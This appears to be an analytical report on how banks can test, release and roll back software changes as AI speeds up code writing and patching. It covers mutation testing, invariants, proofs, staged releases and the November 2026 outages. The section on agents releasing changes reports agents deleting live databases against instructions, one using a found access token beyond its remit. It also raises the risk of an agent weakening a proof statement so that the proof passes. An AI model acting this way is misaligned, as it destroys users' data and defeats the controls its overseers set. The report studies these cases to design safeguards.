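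The workload looks manageable for a bank that limits the method to its riskiest changes. Google planted an average of about 22 faults per change, and its tests missed 2.7 of them. At that rate, 60 risky changes a day would leave about 160 uncaught faults, or 14 hours of work at five minutes each. Reading the same 60 changes takes 45 hours. Longer changes or weaker tests would leave more uncaught faults to review. In a COBOL program with no tests, every planted fault would go uncaught, so the method would give the bank no new information.

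Meta uses language models to write tests for faults that its existing tests miss. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that starts from a description of something that could go wrong, in this case a past privacy bug. The system plants similar faults in the code, keeps those that the existing tests miss, and discards any that seem not to change the code's behavior. It then writes a test that passes on the original code and fails on the faulty version.

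The system went through 10,795 classes (units of code) in late 2024 and planted 9,095 faults that the existing tests missed. It classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour and produced 571 tests. Of these, 277 ran no new lines, so a firm that judged tests by line coverage would have discarded them. In trials on Messenger and WhatsApp, engineers accepted 73% of the tests they reviewed, though they judged only 36% relevant to privacy. The system used Llama 3.1 70B, a model far behind current ones.

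These tests all pass on the current code, so they cannot reveal a fault that is already there. They can catch one that a later change introduces, which becomes more valuable as changes arrive faster. Meta's *LLMs Are the Key to Mutation Testing and Better Compliance* (2025) points to the company's records of past bugs as a source of faults to imitate. A bank could start from its incident log and ask an LLM for faults that resemble, for example, the duplicated payments at RBS.

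### Invariants for money

An invariant avoids the problem of a model writing its own expected answers. It applies to every input, so nobody has to work out the right result for each case. Someone other than the code's author can write it once, and the bank can then check it after every change.

Testers can check invariants with random inputs, a method called property-based testing. A program called a generator creates accounts and a sequence of transactions, runs them through the code and checks the invariant at the end. If the check fails, the program removes transactions one at a time until it has the shortest sequence that still fails, which is usually short enough for a programmer to understand.

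Whether random tests find a bug can depend on how their inputs are chosen. Suppose a transfer program reads both balances, subtracts the amount from one, adds it to the other, and then saves both. If a customer with $100 transfers $40 from an account to the same account, the program calculates new balances of $60 and $140, saves the $60, and then overwrites it with $140. The customer has gained $40. A test generator that picks both accounts at random from 10 million will pick the same one twice about once in 10 million transfers, while one that picks from five accounts will do so about once in five.

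Random payments of up to $1,000 will also hit a limit of exactly $150.00 only about once in 100,000 tries, so the generator should often pick amounts at, just above and just below each limit.

The table shows four invariants and the past failures they relate to.

| Invariant | Random inputs that attack it | Past failure |
|---|---|---|
| Debits equal credits, and accounts holding payments in transit return to zero by the end of the run | Transfers among a few accounts, with one bank's batch stopped halfway | RBS, 2012, when Ulster Bank's batch fell more than a day behind |
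| Every accepted payment posts exactly once | Stopping the batch at a random point, restarting it, loading a file twice | RBS, 2012, when customers found missing and duplicated payments |
| Shares bought plus shares in open child orders never exceed shares ordered | Random order sizes and partial executions, with every flag setting on every installed version | Knight, 2012 |
| A customer's session shows only accounts that customer may see | Many customers logged in at once, asking for each other's accounts | TSB, 2018, when 440 customers had their finances exposed or saw someone else's |

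The simple version of the first invariant, that debits equal credits, would probably not have caught any of these failures. A payment that has left one bank but not reached the other normally sits in a holding account, so the books still balance. Requiring holding accounts to return to zero exposes the unfinished batch.

The share invariant also needs exact wording. A router may send 400 shares to one exchange, cancel the order when nobody sells, and send the same 400 elsewhere. It has then correctly sent 800 shares for an order of 400, but a test that shares sent never exceed shares ordered would fail. Counting only executed shares and shares still in open orders avoids this false alarm.

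The invariants in the table do not catch rounding errors, which the planted-fault test at American Express also missed every time, but a check on total interest can. If a program rounds interest to the nearest cent on 10 million accounts, the gains and losses mostly cancel, and the total typically differs from the exact figure by about $9. If the program cuts off fractions of a cent instead, the total is about $50,000 too low. A separate program that adds up the exact interest would show that shortfall on the first night.

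A system can satisfy its invariants and still be wrong, however. A core banking system that refused every payment would satisfy all four in the table, so a bank still needs tests with expected answers.

### Machine-checked proof

Random tests can try millions of cases, but a proof covers every possible case, including inputs that an attacker would choose. The programmer states a property in a formal language, such as "for any two accounts and any amount, a transfer leaves the total of all balances unchanged". A person or a model then writes a logical argument for it, and a program called a proof assistant checks every step. For the faulty transfer program, the argument fails when the two accounts are the same, so the proof assistant will not accept it until someone fixes how the program handles that case.

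A proof guarantees only the stated property. A transfer program can leave the total unchanged while doing nothing or paying the wrong person. If the bank's formal rule for overdrafts had used "less than", a proof would have confirmed that the code refuses the $150 payment.

The proof also depends on its assumptions about how the code runs. For example, Blain's tool passed some faulty COBOL translations because its proofs ignored truncation. A proof of the source code also doesn't cover which version is on which server, so it would not have helped Knight.

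Proof used to be too expensive for most software, but its cost is falling quickly. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a proof assistant, in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long and took about six billion output tokens (the units of text a model produces). At an assumed price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $150,000. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician had a five-year grant to do the same job.

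Proving most software properties takes much less mathematics than proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but a bank would have to do more of the groundwork. The agents were following a published human proof of a theorem that fits on one line, whereas nobody has published an agreed statement of what a core banking system should do. As models take over the proving, more of the work will be writing such statements, which requires people who know the bank's rules.

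The proof assistant checks all 13 million lines of proof, so people only have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This suits a bank with too few reviewers. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that its theorem matched the version in Lean's main public library. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* adds that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for skipped steps. A bank should run the same checks on any proof an agent writes.

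Companies already use proof in some areas, such as access control. Amazon's engineers modelled Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what, in Lean. They proved, among other things, that a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it. Customers use a separate program, so the engineers also run random requests through that program and the Lean model and compare the answers.

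A bank could begin with proofs about small pieces of code, such as the function that posts a transfer, the check on who may see an account, or the counter in an order router. For each, the statement to be proved is short, and a product owner can read it. When the code changes, an agent can repair the proof, but it should not be able to edit the statement, because the easiest way to make a failing proof pass is to prove something weaker.

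## Releasing a change in stages, and stopping or reversing it

A change can pass every test and still fail in live use, because real servers, data and timing differ from the testers' copy. In a staged release, a firm first applies the change to a small share of servers, accounts or orders, and expands the release only if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from unforeseen faults if someone notices them while the share is still small.

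### From installation to full use

Installing new code and switching it on work best as separate steps. Operators first install the new version on every server with the new behaviour turned off. A program then calculates a fingerprint of the code and settings on each server and compares it with the fingerprint of the version that passed the tests. A fingerprint is a short string that changes if any character in the code or settings does. The program should find the servers by scanning the network, not from the installation tool's list. Knight had no such check when it failed to install new code on its eighth server.

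Once the fingerprints match, operators switch the change on for perhaps 1% of accounts and compare them with a similar group still on the old code. The team should agree beforehand which figures to watch, what result stops the release and who decides, because if it sets limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to explain bad ones away. For a new overdraft fee, it might watch the number of fees, failed payments and complaints, and stop if any account outside the intended group pays a different fee. If nothing is wrong, operators extend the change to 10% of accounts and then to all of them.

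### What a small share can reveal

Suppose a bank with 10 million accounts switches a change on for a random 100,000 of them. If a fault affects a share p of accounts, the chance that the first stage includes at least one affected account is:

1 − (1 − p)^100,000

| Fault affects | Expected in the first 100,000 | Chance of at least one | Affected after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
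| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | About 10% | 10 |

The bank would need about 3 million accounts in the first stage to have a 95% chance of including one affected by the rarest of these faults. Missing that fault is tolerable if it costs ten customers a few dollars each, but not if it sends out ten large companies' payrolls twice.

The bank also has to notice the fault. If only 5% of customers complain about a wrong fee, there is a 40% chance that the bank hears from at least one of ten affected customers. Totals can hide the problem too. If about 100 of the 100,000 accounts have a failed payment on an ordinary day, that number typically varies by about ten, so ten extra failures would look normal. A separate program that recalculates every fee would find all ten errors.

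The accounts in the first stage need to resemble the rest. Staff accounts are convenient but unrepresentative, because few employees have a business loan or an account opened before 1987. The stage must also last long enough to show the change's effects. If interest posts monthly, a two-day trial of a new interest calculation may end before any interest posts.

When AI speeds up the writing of changes, many will be in partial release at once. A bank that starts releasing 20 changes a day and monitors each for three days will have 60 in partial release at any time. If each change goes to its own random 1% of accounts, two affected accounts are usually enough to identify the cause, because a change that didn't cause the fault would seldom have gone to both. Faults that arise only when two changes interact are much harder to find. At a bank with about 10 million accounts, only about 1,000 would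 have any given pair of changes, so a fault that affects one in 10,000 of the accounts with both would probably go unnoticed until both changes had been released to all accounts.

### Routers, batch runs and migrations

On a trading router, even a small share of the servers can cause enormous losses, as Knight's eighth server did. The first stage should therefore limit the amount traded as well as the number of servers. For example, the limits could be one stock, orders of 100 shares and a total position of $50,000. This stage should run through a market opening and a close, when trading is heaviest, and it must have an automatic stop.

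An overnight batch run works on whole files, so a bank can stage a change to it only if it can split the accounts into groups, run the new code on one group and combine the results with the old code's output for the rest. If later jobs need a single file or total, splitting may create more risk than it removes. In that case, the bank depends on the parallel run it did beforehand. It should choose an ordinary night for the release and hold outgoing payment files until the checks pass.

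A release plan needs a deadline for going back to the old code. Suppose the batch window runs from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., a run takes three and a half hours, and restoring the files takes half an hour. Staff must decide by 2 a.m. whether to restore the files and rerun the batch with the old code, which gives them half an hour to check the results after the new run finishes. If a run takes five hours, the deadline is 12.30 a.m., when the new run is half done, so they need to check the results after each job.

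A bank can migrate its customers in groups, but it must then run both systems at once and keep track of which one holds each account. Payments between customers in different groups must cross between the systems, and the holders of a joint account must move together. TSB rejected this approach partly because of its difficulty and cost. A bank that moves everyone at once can still make reversible trial moves first, like the bank in IBM's example.

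### Limits outside the changed code

Staged releases depend on someone watching the right figures, but fixed limits in a separate program can work even when nobody understands the fault. For a router, these limits might cover order size, orders per second, and the firm's position in each stock and overall. The program should count shares from the exchanges' reports, because a router with a broken counter would give the wrong number.

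Trading continues until the stop takes effect, so the position ends up above the limit:

final position ≈ limit + dollars traded per second × seconds until the stop

Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. With a $50 million limit and an automatic stop that took two seconds, the positions would have reached about $55 million. If a person had needed five minutes to read the alert and act, they would have reached about $790 million.

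Banks can put similar limits on a batch run. A program might hold a payment file if its total is more than 20% above the usual figure for that day of the month. A file that contained every payment twice would exceed this limit, but an extra cent on every account would not.

To find smaller errors, a bank needs reconciliation, the comparison of two records of the same money. It can compare the sum of customer balances with its general ledger (the bank's overall books), and its own record of payments sent with the payment network's statement. The second comparison is stronger evidence because the changed code did not produce the network's statement. Customer balances and the ledger can agree on a wrong amount if one faulty program feeds both. A bank that releases changes every day should reconcile several times a day, or it may release dozens more changes before a mismatch appears.

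A kill switch is a control outside the program that stops it immediately if it exceeds a limit or a person gives the order. A router's switch might cancel open orders and cut the connection to the exchanges, though the firm would still hold any unwanted shares. Each switch needs a named owner on every shift who can use it without asking permission. Suppose an unnecessary five-minute stop costs $50,000 in lost business, while five more minutes of a fault like Knight's costs $50 million. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault exceeds 0.1%.

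Stopping a bank's payments can delay salaries and house purchases, so banks need separate switches to stop different kinds of payment. The model that writes a change should have no access to the limits or the switches.

### Going back after the data has changed

Once new code has posted transactions, reinstalling the old version is not enough to reverse the change. Suppose a bank releases a change at 10 p.m. and finds a fault at 2 p.m. the next day. Restoring the previous night's backup would erase 16 hours of salaries, card payments and cash withdrawals. The bank could replay them through the old program if it had kept a record of every one, but it would have to avoid sending outgoing payments twice. RBS processed about 20 million transactions a day in 2014, and replaying that many at 1,000 a second would take about five and a half hours.

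Programmers can make a change to a data format reversible by doing it gradually. Suppose the old code stores interest in whole cents and the new code needs hundredths of a cent. Programmers first add a new field beside the old one and have the program write to both while still reading the old one. When the two fields agree apart from the fractions, the program starts reading the new field but keeps writing to both. Programmers delete the old field weeks later, in a separate change. Until then, the bank can return to the old code and lose only fractions of a cent. A model asked to tidy the program might delete the old field too early because it looks redundant.

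A bank can do the same for a whole migration by copying each new transaction back to the old system. Sometimes one system will record a transaction that the other misses, so staff need to compare the two every day and decide beforehand which system's record to use when they differ.

Repairing forward, or correcting the new version while it stays in use, is usually safer than returning to the old version when the old program cannot read the new records, when money has left the bank, or when nobody has rehearsed the return. RBS's failure in 2012 came from returning to old software without testing the move. If a new rule charges 3,000 accounts $10 too much, the bank can switch off the rule and post 3,000 refunds as new entries, so its books show both the mistake and the correction.

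Rolling back is better than repairing the new version when nobody knows the cause of the problem, the old version still works with the current data, and staff have practised rolling back. Language models make repair more tempting because they can write a fix in minutes, but testing that fix may still take hours.

### Rehearsals and staff

Staff should practise a rollback on a full-sized copy of the system, with an ordinary night's data, and time it. They should also rehearse the decision to roll back by telephoning the person who would have to make it at 2 a.m. Running the exercise without the engineer who knows the system best shows whether the others can do it alone.

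More changes also require more staff to handle incidents. If each incident takes three people four hours, a bank that makes 200 changes a day needs about five full-time staff for incidents at the FCA's 2019 incident rate, and one that makes 600 needs about fourteen. Some incidents will overlap, so the second bank cannot send the same two COBOL engineers to all of them.

Spotify faced a similar increase when AI more than doubled the number of changes its engineers merged each month. The company changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity to keep up, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). A bank has more reason to add this capacity before the number of changes rises, because faulty payments are harder to reverse than errors in a music service.

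### Delivery speed and failure

Much of the evidence on how AI affects the speed and reliability of releases comes from DORA, a Google research programme unrelated to the EU financial law with the same initials. In 2024, DORA associated each 25% increase in AI adoption with 1.5% lower throughput (how many changes reach live use and how fast) and 7.2% higher instability (how often releases need urgent repair or unplanned follow-up work). DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), based on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers, found that people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported higher instability.

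DORA tested one defence of fast releases, that quick repairs make up for more frequent failures, and found no evidence for it. Instability was still associated with worse products and more burnout, and heavier AI use did not weaken the link. More than 40% of DORA's respondents said restoring service usually took a day or longer, by which time a bank would have missed a batch run.

About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their changes caused problems that needed repair, far above the 1.6% in the FCA's data. But the two sources define such problems differently, and the survey figures are respondents' estimates. The survey compares different people at one time, so it cannot show that AI caused the instability. Also, 61% of respondents had never used agents that work without direct supervision, so the results mostly describe older ways of using AI.

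Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget he was not surprised that speed improved before stability, because teams are always under pressure to move faster. DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) predicts a temporary drop in productivity and a period of instability at most organisations that adopt AI. Expected causes include the "verification tax" (the time developers spend checking generated code) and the need for testing and change approval to grow with the amount of code. The forecast is meant to help managers plan budgets, and DORA does not know how large the drop will be or how long it will last.

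More recent figures are somewhat better. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. The success rate on main branches, the shared copies of code that teams usually release from, had recovered from a five-year low, and developers were fixing breakages sooner, but most teams still weren't delivering faster. Confident Commit is a newsletter owned by CircleCI, which sells the tools that produced the data. The runs also happen before release, so they cannot show whether live systems failed less.

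Banks with old systems will probably gain less from AI than the average firm. Google Cloud's summary of the 2025 DORA results reports little or no benefit for teams held back by slow processes and tightly coupled systems. Many core banking systems fit that description. DORA also found that AI use was associated with larger gains in team performance where people used rollback more often. That finding is about undoing changes to code, which is much easier than undoing changes to account data.

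### Whether AI agents should release or reverse changes

An agent that could release and reverse changes by itself would save staff time and might react to faults faster than they could. But several agents with access to live systems have already done damage. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a programming platform, when it wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a declared freeze on changes, which had not removed the agent's access.

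Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, describes a similar case from spring 2026. An agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked. According to the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account.

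Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted the data immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same 48-hour delay to that route. A bank has the same weakness if its release tool requires two approvals but anyone with a password found elsewhere can access the database directly.

Accounts of what caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services in December 2025 conflict. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report in which four unnamed sources said that engineers had let Amazon's Kiro agent make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames a misconfigured role, meaning wrongly set permissions, and says any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the interruption affected one cost-reporting service in one of its 39 regions.

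Both accounts could be true, since the agent may have chosen the action and the role may have allowed it. Amazon has an interest in defending Kiro, and outsiders cannot question the anonymous sources. In March 2026, Amazon also disputed reports that AI-written code had caused several outages of its online store. It said that only one recent incident involved AI tools, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread further than it should have.

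None of these incidents happened at a bank, and they do not show how often agents fail. People delete databases by mistake too. But the agents in the Replit and Cursor cases had instructions not to do what they did, so a bank should enforce its rules through permissions that an agent cannot change.

Those permissions can depend on how easily staff could undo a mistake. Abdelwahab's advice is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". An agent could reasonably pause any release, because a needless pause usually does little harm. It could also reasonably return low-tier changes to the previous version. People should decide when to widen a high-tier or critical release, and only people should restore account data or change a limit.

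People should also control the reinstalling of old code on a router, because doing so increased Knight's losses. For an emergency stop, a fixed limit is faster than an agent and needs no judgement. After the stop, the agent can search the logs for the cause and draft a repair.

Any token the agent receives should expire within hours and permit one kind of action on one system. A bank could also limit the number of releases an agent may start in a day to the number its staff have reversed in one night during rehearsals.

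## Urgent security patches and the US outages of November 2026

An urgent security patch may not leave much time for a staged release. Once a supplier publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, so every server without the patch is exposed. But in November 2026, a series of outages at American banks, companies and government agencies raised concerns that organisations were patching too fast.

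### The outages and the explanations

Microsoft's e-mail and office services failed for hours on Thursday 12 November. The next day, a fault in the air traffic control system grounded all US flights for several hours. On Monday 16 November, JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble withdrawing money and accessing their accounts, according to *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026). The bank resolved the problem that day.

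In the Associated Press report *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026), the bank's spokesman, Joe Evangelisti, blamed "a software bug in an on-premise hardware system", meaning equipment the bank runs itself, and said the problem was "not cyber-related". He called it a Chase-only issue that slowed other banks only in transactions with Chase. The company behind Zelle, a service for sending money between customers of different banks, said its own network was fully working.

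The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, also lost part of its classified network. On Tuesday 17 November it attributed this to "scheduled routine maintenance". The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said organisations were overwhelming very old systems by putting new technology on top of them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack.

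On 18 November, the Washington Sun published a different account, based on three anonymous sources and quoted in Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). Wall Street executives and the NSA had reportedly told members of Congress that the outages came from attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. A congressional official said organisations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for". *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on the same day a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the intelligence committee, linked botched patches to the NSA's outage and the "banking outages".

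Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a House committee there was so far no indication that the incidents were linked. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, conceded that companies' patches were at times "creating short-term disruption".

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, asked lenders whether they had contained the problem and how they were communicating with customers. Its head, Jonathan Gould, called the JPMorgan outage an "isolated incident", but the OCC still planned a thorough investigation, according to *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (Kitson, 2026). The OCC does not appear to have published any findings by 5 December. On 24 November, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time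 AI cybersecurity patching for the recent banking glitches, according to *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026).

### How far the accounts conflict

*Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, rated the Washington Sun's central claim misleading because the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA had all given other explanations. It described the broader theory that AI-accelerated patching overwhelms old systems as unproven.

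The claim that patches caused the outages is fairly called "unproven", but the official explanations do not rule it out. A patch can introduce a software bug, and scheduled maintenance normally includes installing patches. "Not cyber-related" most naturally means that nobody attacked the bank, though it could also mean that security work played no part. Officials could also be right that the outages were unrelated, even if patches caused them, because several organisations might each have broken their own systems while hurrying to fix flaws at the same time.

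The evidence for the patch theory is weaker than the number of reports suggests. Warner sits on a committee that the NSA briefs, so the spokesperson and the Washington Sun's sources may have been repeating the same conversations. Moynihan is well placed to know about patching at Bank of America but not about a hardware system at JPMorgan. It is also unclear how many banks had faults of their own. Forlini lists outages at JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, but Bussewitz and Sweet reported on the Monday that Bank of America's and Citigroup's own services were working. Customers who could not send money to a Chase account may have blamed their own bank.

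Hurried patches probably caused some of that week's outages, since Warner's office, a bank's chief executive and several security specialists all said so. But no named person with direct knowledge has confirmed that a patch caused the JPMorgan outage.

### Flaws found by AI and patches written by AI

The phrase "AI-driven patches" in the headlines can mean either that AI found a flaw that a person then repaired, or that AI wrote the repair. The quoted parts of the Washington Sun's story describe only the first. Moynihan's "real-time AI cybersecurity patching" could mean either. A Slashdot commenter said AI-generated patches were probably the larger problem, but offered no evidence. No published account establishes that a language model wrote any patch involved in the outages.

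AI could also have influenced the outages without writing any code, by recommending which patches to install. Forlini points out that outsiders don't know what the tools reported to the people who approved the fixes, or whether those reports overstated the danger. Amit Shah, who runs the software company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

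The outages are therefore weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code, but better evidence about what happens when changes arrive faster than a bank can test them. AI-written patches would add to those changes. Suppliers patch their own products, but when a model finds a flaw in the bank's own COBOL, the bank has to repair it. Few COBOL programmers are left, so the bank will be tempted to have the model write the repair.

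Bank of America has mostly added people so far. It disclosed in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 internal staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

### What more patches do to the odds

Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record of about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes both figures from the Wall Street Journal. The November update fixed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security company Qualys.

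Suppose each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, and that the patches fail independently. The chance that n patches cause at least one outage is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

The 0.1% is an assumption. As a rough check, the FCA's incident figures for 2019 imply that about 0.22% of changes affected customers.

| Patches in a month | Chance of at least one outage, at 0.1% each | At 0.22% each |
|---|---|---|
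| 170 | 16% | 32% |
| 1,400 | 75% | 96% |

If each patch has a 0.1% chance of causing an outage, the expected number of outages rises from about two a year to about 17. To bring the monthly chance of an outage back to 16% with 1,400 patches a month, the bank would have to cut the risk of each patch to about 0.012%, an eighth of the original risk. That would require better tests, and the bank would have less time to test each patch.

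The sum is too high in one respect, because fixing 1,400 flaws does not take 1,400 separate installations. Microsoft combines many fixes into one update for each product, and no bank runs every product. Fewer installations mean fewer chances of failure, but each installation changes more. If a combined update causes an outage, the bank usually can't remove only the bad fix, so it must either live with the outage or remove the whole update and bring back all the flaws it fixed.

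A bank can first patch the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, but it can't assume that the rest are safe to leave. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 flaws had become public in 2026 and that 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%, were known to have been exploited. If the same share applied to Microsoft's 1,400, only 19 patches would be urgent, and the chance that one of them caused an outage would be about 2%. But a flaw is known to have been exploited only after somebody has been attacked, and UK regulators now expect attackers with advanced AI to exploit new flaws within hours or days.

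### Waiting and haste

Yuval Itzchakov, whose company A Security sells automated attack testing, told Reuters that emergency patches often go into core infrastructure within hours and without the full set of tests. They are also intrusive, because they change kernels (the core of an operating system), network components and other software that many programs depend on. Delay and haste each have an expected cost:

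cost of waiting = daily chance of a break-in × loss from a break-in × days waited

cost of haste = extra chance that an untested patch fails × loss from an outage

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flaw in a bank's customer login server creates a 0.5% chance per day of a break-in that would cost $200 million. Each day of waiting to patch it then costs $1 million on average. An untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $20 million outage, compared with 0.1% for a tested one, so skipping the tests costs $380,000 on average. The bank should therefore not wait two days for full tests. But it should still run any set of tests that removes most of the outage risk in well under nine hours, because nine hours of waiting also costs about $380,000.

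Now suppose the bank can block the risky kind of request at its outer firewall, which cuts the daily chance of a break-in by 90%. Waiting then costs $100,000 a day, so full tests are worthwhile if they take less than about four days.

For a server that runs the overnight batch and that outsiders cannot reach directly, the bank should instead finish testing if the chance of a break-in is 0.005% a day and a failed patch would cost $100 million. Waiting then has an expected cost of $10,000 a day, compared with $1.9 million for skipping the tests. The chance of a break-in is that low only if the server really is out of reach, and an attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop may be able to reach it.

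Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities for a particular flaw. The calculations are still useful because they show which facts matter most. A bank can quickly find out whether outsiders can reach a server, even if it cannot measure the chance of an attack.

### An emergency procedure

The bank first needs to know whether it runs the affected program, in which version and on which servers. If a model reported the flaw, someone should reproduce it on a test copy before anyone changes the code. A false report leads to a patch that carries the usual risk of an outage and brings no benefit. Staff can then sort each flaw like this:

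| Where the flaw is | Do now | Install the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Internet-facing, and an attack exists or looks easy | Shield it if that takes minutes | The same day, after the short tests below |
| Internet-facing, and an attack looks difficult | Shield it and watch the logs | Within days, after full tests |
| Internal system that posts money or routes orders | Cut any connections it doesn't need | In the next planned release, after full tests |
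| Other internal system | Check that outsiders cannot reach it | With the regular monthly updates |
| Old system whose supplier no longer issues patches | Shield it until replacement | When the bank has written and tested its own repair |

A flaw moves to the top row once any attack exploiting it is confirmed. If the flaw is in a critical system, the shield may have to be drastic, such as disconnecting the system until the short tests finish.

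A shield makes a flaw harder to exploit without changing the faulty program. Staff can switch off the feature that contains the flaw, block requests that look like the attack, or allow connections only from named machines. A filter that blocks any message containing an apostrophe might also reject payments to customers with one in their names, so staff should first test it on a day's recorded traffic. Attackers may find a way around a filter, so each filter needs an expiry date by which the patch must be in place.

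Security patches suit differential testing unusually well, because most of them should change nothing for an honest customer, so staff can treat every difference as a fault until someone explains it. Even for the most urgent patch, staff should never skip these tests:

1. Install the patch on a copy of the live system, restart it and confirm that everything starts.
2. Try the attack on the copy, to confirm that the patch closes the flaw.
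3. Log in, check a balance, make a payment and withdraw cash, using the same outside connections as the live system where possible.
4. Replay an ordinary night's batch run, or a day's orders for a router, and compare the results.
5. Remove the patch from the copy and confirm that the earlier version still works with data the patched version wrote.

If the replay takes three and a half hours and the other tests take two, the whole set takes five and a half hours. That fits within the nine hours in the login example, but only if the copy is ready when the patch arrives. The fifth test is the easiest to drop under pressure, and RBS lacked it in 2012.

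Full load tests and tests of rare dates and unusual account types can wait until after the release, but the bank should record which tests it postponed and when it will run them. A programmer should still read every line of a model-written patch before release, and should be suspicious if the patch uses 400 lines to fix a missing login check.

A bank should not patch batch programs in the middle of a run, because the old code might calculate interest for some accounts and the new code for the rest. A trading firm can usually patch its router after the market closes. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave unpatched until then, disconnecting the router is safer than changing it while it is handling orders.

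### What supervisors asked for

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the eurozone's largest banks, told them in May 2026 to speed up their technical fixes because of AI. US regulators had set no formal expectations at that time (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*). In July the ECB set a deadline of 31 October for closing AI-related gaps in cyber defences. The order also covered the European units of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks*).

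The JPMorgan outage came 16 days after that deadline, but no source connects the two. A shared deadline is still a risk, because banks that depend on each other may all make their riskiest changes in the same few weeks.

British authorities have relied on advice. In a joint statement in May, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to consider automated and AI-enabled defences that could work at a speed comparable to AI-driven attacks. They also wanted spending to reflect the extra exposure from old systems that suppliers no longer support, according to Financial Reporter's *Firms must take action to prevent AI-driven attacks*. In September the FCA published what firms had told it about using AI to find flaws, including the value of the controls around a model. This publication added no new rules, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026).

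The most detailed British document appeared on 19 November, three days after the JPMorgan outage. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) describes it as a set of non-binding "effective practices" from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. The regulators want firms to replace periodic patching with continuous monitoring, starting with external-facing systems and working inwards. They encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly "hot patching", which updates a program without interrupting service.

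Hot patching suits a group of web servers better than a core banking system. It avoids the interruption of a restart, but a faulty patch still takes effect and can reach every server within minutes. A bank that patches automatically should still run the short tests automatically first.

The regulators also warned that advanced AI systems can give different results when they assess the same software twice, so firms need to validate the output. A clean scan doesn't prove that a program has no flaws. The regulators wrote that human oversight must be "meaningful, risk-based and capable of changing outcomes". Someone who has to approve 200 patches in a morning could hardly provide that kind of oversight.

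The regulators expect boards to seek assurance that controls will work during an incident. Faster patching will cause some interruptions however well a bank prepares, so a board that asks for it should also decide how much disruption it will accept. Closing the mobile app for two hours on a Tuesday afternoon, with notice, may be better than leaving a serious flaw open until the weekend or installing the patch untested.

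Firms face pressure to move quickly. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the most advanced AI's hacking abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in all but one month of the previous five years, though some of the rise may come from better detection or reporting.

### A failure of implementation, or the cost of repair

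Shah calls the outages "a failure of implementation". On this view, the tools find flaws in seconds but do not identify what else a repair will break, and firms have connected them to a release process that is too slow to keep up. Jeff Collins, head of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds flaws at machine speed while testing and deployment remain "stuck at human speed". The remedy would be to test faster or install fewer patches at once.

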